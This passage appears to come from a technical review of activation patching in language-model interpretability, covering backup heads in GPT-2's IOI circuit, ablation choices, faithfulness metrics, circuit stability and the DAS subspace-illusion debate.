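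They also tested whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. After ablating the name movers, they froze heads at their intact outputs to prevent those heads from responding. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Adding the top eight to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, as measured by the circuit's response to losing the name movers.

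### What the 0.941 leaves out

Only eight of the 141 candidate heads are documented backups, so the method can have a high AUC and still make many errors at the top of its ranking. Its top eight heads included four documented backups, and its top 20 included six. Some of the other heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed, but the score can't establish that.

The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 also overstates how hard it is to find backup heads in an intact network. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes varied with those of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, without any ablation. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the indirect object gave 0.96, though this relies on knowing what name movers do. The theoretical argument applies only to methods that use a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. It doesn't rule out finding a dormant backup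 from its attention pattern or similarity to known heads.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a method can match the labels without matching the mechanism. They compared ablating the name movers and the method's top eight heads with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the method's eight. The method improves on random selection, but a gap of 0.99 is large given that ablating all 11 documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

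The researcher also has to supply the primary set. It need not be complete, since one of the three name movers was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four irrelevant heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74. On a new task, the researcher would first have to find the primary components by other means, and self-repair may have lowered those components' scores too.

Evidence from other settings is weaker, partly because GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one with documented backups. Gong and colleagues tested 12 combinations of prompt template and primary set, comparing each head's score with how much freezing that head reduced the compensation. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the selected heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads along with them. But a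 gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better when averaged over model families.

### Pinning witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use a different approach that doesn't require a known primary set. They patch one set of components while holding some later ones at their values from the original run. They call the held components witnesses, a term from the philosophical literature on causes that are preempted or have backups.

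With $M$ as the patched set and $W$ as the witnesses, the noising effect becomes

$$NIE_{M;W} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

In the two-head example, pinning B at its clean value of 0 stops it from compensating, so ablating A causes a drop of 2 instead of 0.5. Pinning every later component would give A's direct effect, while pinning none gives ordinary noising. Pinning only some of them as witnesses gives interventions between these two cases.

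Using witnesses reversed the ranking of the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit. Without witnesses, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which would suggest that the backups account for most of the effect. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Pinning corrects the score of a primary component but doesn't reveal a dormant backup. In the example, B's own effect is zero whatever happens to later components, so a researcher can detect B only by patching A and B at the same time. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore average the effect over many patched sets and witnesses.

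### Searching over sets with JuntaLearner

Sampling enough sets to score every head is too slow for large models. JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues propose, instead learns which sets to test. Each head has an inclusion score, and training repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise to the inclusion scores and select the $k$ highest heads. Do this several times to obtain several sets.
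2. Patch each set on the same prompt pairs, pinning some proportion of the later heads, and measure the effect.
3. Adjust the inclusion scores so that sets with large effects become more likely.

The third step needs a gradient, but a head is either in a set or out of it. The researchers therefore use the actual selection when running the model and a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The set size $k$ starts large so that joint effects can appear, then shrinks during training to distinguish between the members of a successful set. The final ranking is based on the gradients recorded during training.

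The researchers tested the method on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness and kill, they reported net, a circuit's kill score on its own task minus the average damage to other tasks. They averaged each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving more weight to small ones.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
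| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, another learned method | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than noising heads one at a time and ranking them by signed effect. The scores in the first row are inflated because the researchers used those same scores to pick the best settings for each task. Interactions clearly affect what a joint ablation does, but these results suggest that they only modestly change which heads rank highest.

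The search over sets also helped more consistently than the witnesses did. Starting with large sets rather than training on single heads improved all three measures in all three models. Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they did not test this.

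JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. The compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of candidates, unlike the compute needed to noise heads one at a time. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for single-head noising. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than single-head noising. The main experiments covered only attention heads.

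### Do the backup heads respond?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a finding that seems to contradict the usual account of backup heads, which implies that ablating the name movers should make their backups more important. When the researchers ablated the name movers, three of the four backups that most resemble them hardly changed in importance. The table gives each head's effect in the intact network and the change in that effect after the ablation.

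| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact network | Effect when ablated alone | Change after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | +0.02 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | +0.07 |
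| 9.7 | Attends to the subject's second mention | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the subject's first mention | −0.36 | +0.60 |

Before interpreting the difference, we need to compare what the three studies did. They gave the ablated heads different values and measured different effects.

| Study | Value given to ablated heads | Main evidence about the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Each head's direct effect after the name movers are gone |
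| Gong and colleagues | Zero | Direct and total effects, mostly for the eight heads as a group |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Value from one prompt with three unrelated names | Change in each head's total effect |

Part of the conflict disappears because the backups' average effect can rise even if some of them don't respond. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the average total effect of the eight backups rose from 0.046 to 0.102. The average rise in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data is larger, at 0.13, but heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four fifths of it. Gong and colleagues describe only one backup individually, head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. It is also the only one of the four name-mover-like backups whose effect clearly grew in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data.

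How Wang and colleagues chose the heads explains more of it. They selected heads with a large direct effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect had grown, so a head that made a modest contribution all along would also qualify. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 may be examples, since ablating either one in the intact network lowers the logit difference by more than 2%.

Direct and total effects could also diverge. If ablating the name movers made head 10.10 write the right name more strongly, a later head might suppress that name in response. The direct effect of 10.10 would then grow while its total effect stayed the same. This explanation could not apply to head 11.2, which is in the last layer and has no attention heads after it.

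The choice of ablation value may matter too. Zero ablation removes the name movers' output, while a value from another prompt makes them copy an unrelated name. A backup head that responds only when no name has been copied would react to the first intervention but not the second. However, the averages that Wang and colleagues used also preserve the information that some name is being copied, and the network still compensated. Gong and colleagues found similar AUCs with four kinds of replacement value, but they did not use prompts with unrelated names, and an AUC for the group can't show whether a particular head responded.

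The evidence therefore supports the claim that the group responds, and that heads 10.6, 10.2 and 11.2 each respond individually. It doesn't establish that heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 take over from the name movers, although these three look most like replacements. Measuring the direct and total effects of all eight heads, before and after ablating the name movers with each kind of value, would show which explanation is right for each head.

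## How results change with the replacement value, the prompt and the metric

The disagreement over the backup heads may come partly from the choice of replacement value. Researchers can test whether a choice like this matters by repeating the experiment with only that choice changed. If the result changes, the two versions may measure different effects, in which case both can be right. It is also possible that one version put the network into an abnormal state, or that the sample of prompts was too small to give a stable result.

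### Rankings under noising and denoising

Researchers can easily change the direction of the patch. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised and denoised every attention head on five tasks in GPT-2 small and several other models, then compared the heads' rankings by average NIE (from noising) and by average PIE (from denoising).

| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation, GPT-2 small |
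|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The ending of the first year becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The fifth task, gender bias, had an intermediate correlation of 0.603. Agreement was even lower in larger models, with correlations as low as 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

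Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the prompts. When the prompts are similar, the interaction (INT), which is the difference between NIE and PIE, stays small.

However, the number of altered words is a poor measure of this distance. Greater-Than pairs differ in one number and subject-verb pairs in one word, yet their correlations are 0.513 and 0.996. The theory concerns how far the activations move and how sharply the later layers curve between the original and replacement values, and the comparison across tasks measures neither directly. Prompt wording also can't explain why the same task gives less agreement in a larger model. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, since a rank correlation gives the order of heads with almost no effect as much weight as the order of the heads that matter.

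The table shows which heads change rank. It gives scores for individual heads on IOI in GPT-2 small with unrelated names, with each head's rank out of 144 in brackets.

| Head | Class | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
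| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

A researcher who used only noising would conclude that name mover 9.6 harms the task. Noising also underrates the four backups that behave like name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Denoising misses eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE.

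The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the 26 in the published circuit, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. This comparison favours noising, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit by corrupting parts of clean runs, as noising does. Both lists leave out the negative name movers because the effects are ranked by signed value. Ranking by absolute size would include them and move head 9.6 from 142nd place to ninth under noising.

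The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have near-zero PIEs, probably because the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John. Denoising one of these heads inserts its clean output, including any signal that a name has been repeated. Even if this signal directs the name movers to the right position, they will copy an unrelated name from there, which does little to the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Denoising a name mover works because its clean output already contains "Mary". Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near-zero PIEs to the absence of a repeated name from the corrupted prompt, which is probably a less complete explanation because denoising restores any repetition signal in the head's output.

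When the names are swapped, the corrupted prompt contains both Mary and John, and the two rankings nearly match. However, noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. This agreement is therefore evidence that INT is small for those prompts, but it is not evidence that either ranking is complete.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

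Ablating a component requires a replacement value, and some values do more damage than the loss of the component's information alone. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component encoded about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value, which may make the network process the prompt as if it were a different one or contradict what other components encode.

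Suppose a component passes the number 9 to a later layer on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half. The logit difference is 3 minus the square of any error in the number passed.

| Replacement | Average drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Zero | (81 + 121) / 2 = 101 |
| Mean, 10 | 1 |
| Value from a randomly chosen prompt | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all delete the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the current prompt. The other 100 units of damage under zero ablation come from giving the later layer a number far outside its normal range. Resampling inserts only normal values, but half the time it inserts the wrong one for the prompt, so it does twice as much damage as mean ablation.

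Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least damage. If $M(X)$ is the network's ordinary output on prompt $X$, $M(X, a)$ its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ a measure of how far apart the two are, their optimal ablation sets the component to

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\left[L(M(X,a),\, M(X))\right]$$

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, which is 10 in the example above. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

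They compared these methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The second column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component. The third gives each method's rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same prompt with the names replaced by random ones.

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
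|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about 90% of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component. Mean and resample ablation rank components similarly, but resample ablation does more damage.

Using optimal ablation as the standard is open to question. Its measure of a component's importance leaves out any constant the component supplies that the rest of the network needs, and the fitted constant may be one that the component never produces. The third column measures agreement with another ablation method, rather than with each component's true importance, which is unknown. Still, the second column shows that the raw drop after zero ablation is a poor estimate of how much information the network has lost.

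Zero ablation was also disruptive in other experiments. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the components that one task requires. Under zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well, probably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers.

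A harsher replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models, then set each circuit's outputs to zero. With one attribution method, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. The circuits overlapped heavily and consisted largely of the same MLPs, which explains the result better than zeros damaging the network whatever the task.

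### Noise, word swaps and the metric

Choosing how to corrupt the prompt raises similar problems. In 2023, researchers commonly either added random noise to the vectors that represent the key words or replaced those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods systematically in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using only denoising.

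Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, at the last word of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLPs at a time on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, and across window sizes the peak was two to five times as high as with word swaps. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, making it 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

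In another model, word swaps gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training. On IOI prompts, the name movers normally give 58% of their attention to the indirect object. With noise on the subject's second mention, they gave 26% to the indirect object and 21% to the subject's first mention. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had disrupted something besides the information these heads pass on. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a specific reason to prefer word swaps when suitable ones exist.

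The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject's second mention, they missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the indirect object and the subject's first mention, almost every method they tried found all three name movers. Both results are correct, because the first test traces how the network identifies the repeated name and the second traces the names themselves.

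Some components can go undetected because of the metric. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they swapped the subject's second mention, the right name had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could have an effect lower than −0.03. The cut-off for harmful heads was −0.027, and negative name mover 11.10 went undetected with a score of −0.022. When they used three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, too low for either negative name mover to be detected. They detected both with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

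In the factual prompts, the metric also changed which position looked more important. With noise, the summed effect at the subject's last word was 1.74 times the effect at its middle words when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% means that the right name's logit lead over the wrong name is larger in the circuit than in the whole network, and a score below 0% means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

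They changed one choice at a time. Ablating the connections outside the circuit gave higher scores than ablating whole components outside it. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing only the positions named in the circuit. When they ablated whole components, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and scores rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. The order of the names in the sentence also affected the score. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used a different combination of methods, so the scores from those studies are not directly comparable.

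Even the order of the arithmetic matters, as two invented prompts show.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.75 | |

Dividing the averages gives 85%, while averaging the percentages gives about 288%. The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt (off by 0.4) than on the first (off by 1). Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead, and on some individual prompts the share recovered reached tens of thousands of percent.

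In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that this variation between individual prompts is largely benign, since extreme scores often come from how the score is defined, not from a defect in the circuit. That would explain the most extreme outliers, but Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, a spread that a few scores with tiny denominators can't produce. The circuit therefore matches the network much better on average than on many individual prompts.

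Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Mean ablation over prompts with other names preserves whatever is common to all the prompts, including the information that a name should come next, so it tests whether the circuit can select the right name. Zero ablation removes the common information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the network produce a name. Neither method is more correct in general, and a circuit that passes only the mean-ablation test is still a good account of how the network selects between Mary and John.

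### Variation between samples of prompts

An effect can also vary when only the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of patching each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

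Averages become more precise as the sample grows, so variation between prompts alone doesn't establish Méloux and colleagues' inference that identifying stable circuits from a finite sample is precarious. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error over 100 prompts is $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5% of the average. The same applies to single heads. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, name mover 10.0 has an average PIE of 0.821 and a standard deviation between prompts of about 1.05, calculated from their published interval. A single prompt pair would therefore be a poor guide to this head, but over 1,000 pairs the 95% confidence interval is only ±0.065.

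Small errors in the averages matter more when a researcher applies a cut-off, because they may move connections close to it into or out of the circuit. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times (bootstrapping) and searched for a circuit using each sample. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of the two.

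| Source of the new datasets | Average Jaccard index | Share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the original data | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The results are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the circuits were less stable in the Llama models. The rows are hard to compare because the last one covers fewer tasks, as Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Wu and colleagues report that rephrasing can change the circuit because different sentence templates tend to activate different mechanisms. If so, a larger sample from the same templates would make the estimate more precise without revealing the other mechanisms. They also report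 that a new discovery method, CEAP, substantially reduces the variation between samples, which suggests that some of that variation comes from the estimation method.

Méloux and colleagues found even lower overlaps when they changed the search settings, but some of these figures are less dramatic than they look. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit found after one change of settings had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the most typical circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so the index could not have exceeded $10/28$, or 0.36, even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. On IOI, an index of 0.071 came from circuits of 9 and 6 connections with one in common. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence that the network has no stable mechanism.

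The stability of a circuit across examples also depends on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani built a circuit from each of 1,000 examples by keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. They then identified the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. In the median case, these common components made up 89% of a single example's circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but only 4% when the units were individual neurons. However, much the same heads and MLPs appeared whatever the task.

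Li and Subramani also found that two attribution methods produced quite different circuits for the same task, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Changing the task but keeping the same method altered the circuits less, with an index of 0.56. Because these methods are approximations, their disagreement is a strong reason to check the highest-ranked components by exact patching, though it doesn't show that exact patching would be equally unstable.

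### Networks with a known mechanism

No one knows the correct circuit in a language model, so a researcher can't tell whether a changed result is an error or a different correct answer. Researchers can instead test the methods on networks whose mechanism is already known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can then check which components in that transformer a method finds, misses or wrongly includes.

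The correct circuit can depend on the ablation even in a compiled network. Miller and colleagues examined one that reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Resampling its value from another prompt preserves this information, because the positions are the same in every prompt, but zero ablation removes it. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

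An earlier evaluation tested three methods based on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the resampling circuit as the reference and adapted the methods to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, which makes their weights more realistic than compiled ones. On this set, ACDC, a method that ablates connections one by one, identified the true circuits substantially better than methods based on learned masks and was statistically indistinguishable from the integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching. The argument for such a benchmark is that a method that can't recover one simple circuit from a tiny network is unlikely to be reliable in a large model with many overlapping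 mechanisms. This is persuasive as long as the reference circuit and the method use the same kind of ablation.

A method's success is harder to interpret than its failure. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of the 129 compiled programs in InterpBench's repository, so a method that goes wrong only when components interact could still get a perfect score on those 99. In the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Interaction can arise when, for example, the program compares two counts that both differ between the prompts.

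These measurements cover only the compiled programs. The 86 trained networks may contain more interaction, and measuring it would show how well they represent ordinary language models in this respect. Researchers could also report results separately for the 30 programs with some interaction, where a method's success is more informative. *Tracr* acknowledges that no one is likely to compile a full language model. Its networks are still useful for finding bugs and for checking whether a method works under known conditions.

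### Reporting one patching result

A careful report of a patching result should give enough detail for a reader to tell which effect the researcher measured and how stable it is:

- The model, the component and the token positions patched, and whether later components could respond.
- The number of prompt pairs, their templates, and exactly what differs between the clean and corrupted versions.
- The replacement value and the direction of the patch. If the researcher has a matched corrupted prompt, noising, denoising and INT belong together.
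- The metric, including any division by the total effect and the order of averaging.
- The average effect with a confidence interval, and separately the spread between prompts.
- For a circuit, the rule for choosing components and how far the circuit changes when the data are resampled. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

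Testing every combination of replacement value, prompt and metric would be impractical, so the most useful checks vary the choices that could change the conclusion. For example, testing whether a head is harmful requires a metric that can measure harm, and testing whether it is unimportant requires patching in both directions.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested head 9.9 in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, making the corrupted prompts by replacing all the names with unrelated ones. Noising the head lowered the average logit difference by 0.294 (95% confidence interval ±0.037), and denoising it raised the difference by 2.575 (±0.073). The denoising effect was nearly nine times as large, which readers would not know from the noising result alone.

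## Patching a direction inside a component: correlated features and dormant pathways

A head or MLP usually encodes several features, such as a name and its position, so patching its whole output changes them all. To change one feature and keep the rest, researchers patch a single direction in the component's activation space. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features as directions, which need not line up with individual neurons.

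### Changing one direction and keeping the rest

Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activations on two prompts, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The patched activation has A's value along $v$ and B's values in every perpendicular direction. If $h_A = (5, 2)$, $h_B = (1, 7)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the patched activation is $(5, 7)$.

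Patching along a direction isolates a feature only if the other features lie in perpendicular directions. Suppose $h = f u + g w$, where $f$ and $g$ are the strengths of two features and the unit vectors $u$ and $w$ overlap, with $u \cdot w = 0.6$. The value along $u$ is then $f + 0.6g$. If $f = 1$ on both the source and target prompts, but $g = 1$ on the source and $g = 0$ on the target, patching along $u$ raises the target's $f$ from 1 to 1.6.

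The researcher also has to find the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the direction until patching along it changes the output as if the feature had changed. Because DAS chooses the direction by the effect of patching on the output, it can find one that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

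*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can have the intended effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. For example, suppose an activation $(c, d)$ has $c$ equal to −1 or +1 depending on the prompt and $d$ always equal to 0, and the output equals $d$. Makelov and colleagues call $c$ causally disconnected because it tracks the feature but doesn't affect the output. They call $d$ dormant because it could change the output but never varies.

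Now patch from a prompt with $c = +1$ into one with $c = -1$, along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have values of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

| Patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| $c$ only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $d$ only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
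| Along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The difference in $c$ determines how far the patch moves the activation, but part of the movement is along $d$. For a general direction $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$, the patch sets $d$ to $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, or $\sin 2\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect will therefore select the direction that weights the two coordinates equally.

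MLPs easily meet the conditions for this. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix converts their activations into a 768-dimensional update to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later in the model. Some of these dimensions will usually vary with the features the stream carries, because the neurons take the stream as input. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, including those that later heads respond to. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such a mixture in any MLP between two components that communicate through the stream, even if that MLP has no part in the task.

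### An MLP that seemed to carry name position

They tested this on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the indirect object comes first or second, and the name movers in later layers respond to that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that had the same two names in opposite orders, and tested on names, places, objects and a sentence template they had not used in training. A 100% fall in the logit difference means that the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger fall means that the model favours the wrong name.

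| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers' queries use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
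| Its part that the name movers' queries ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results match the toy example. Patching one direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction's two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts.

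The stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The test is less strict here, because every direction in the stream affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues had to define "ignored" as ignored by the three name movers alone, and the ignored part still has some effect (13.9% in the last row).

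Makelov and colleagues also built an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real MLP's. They trained a direction in its neurons and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The logit difference fell by even more than 46.7%. DAS can therefore produce this effect from an MLP that has learned nothing, as long as it is in the right place. Allowing 100 dimensions instead of one didn't solve the problem either. The fall in logit difference from patching the MLP grew only to 62%, and they found the same reliance on the ignored part.

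For anyone who finds a promising direction, they propose these tests:

- Remove the part that later computation ignores and patch along what is left. A genuine direction should keep most of its effect.
- Compare the result with a patch of the whole component.
- Check whether the part that affects the output differs between the prompts in ordinary runs, or whether only the ignored part does.
- Search in the residual stream, where an earlier component's signal at that position can't go around the patch, and identify which components write to the direction and which respond to it.

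### Does the result deserve the word "illusion"?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Activations vary across prompts in many directions, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid directions that have no effect on the next layer. A faithful direction may therefore have a large part that does not affect the next layer, and the same overlap occurs when researchers patch ordinary neurons.

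Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, which has hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, so it returns $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the genuine route and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ as illusory. Patching along either direction from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues split the $h_3$ direction into a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the second part raises the output by 0.8, to 1.8. This is 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

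The 20% loss occurs only if the used part keeps its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss even larger. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$.

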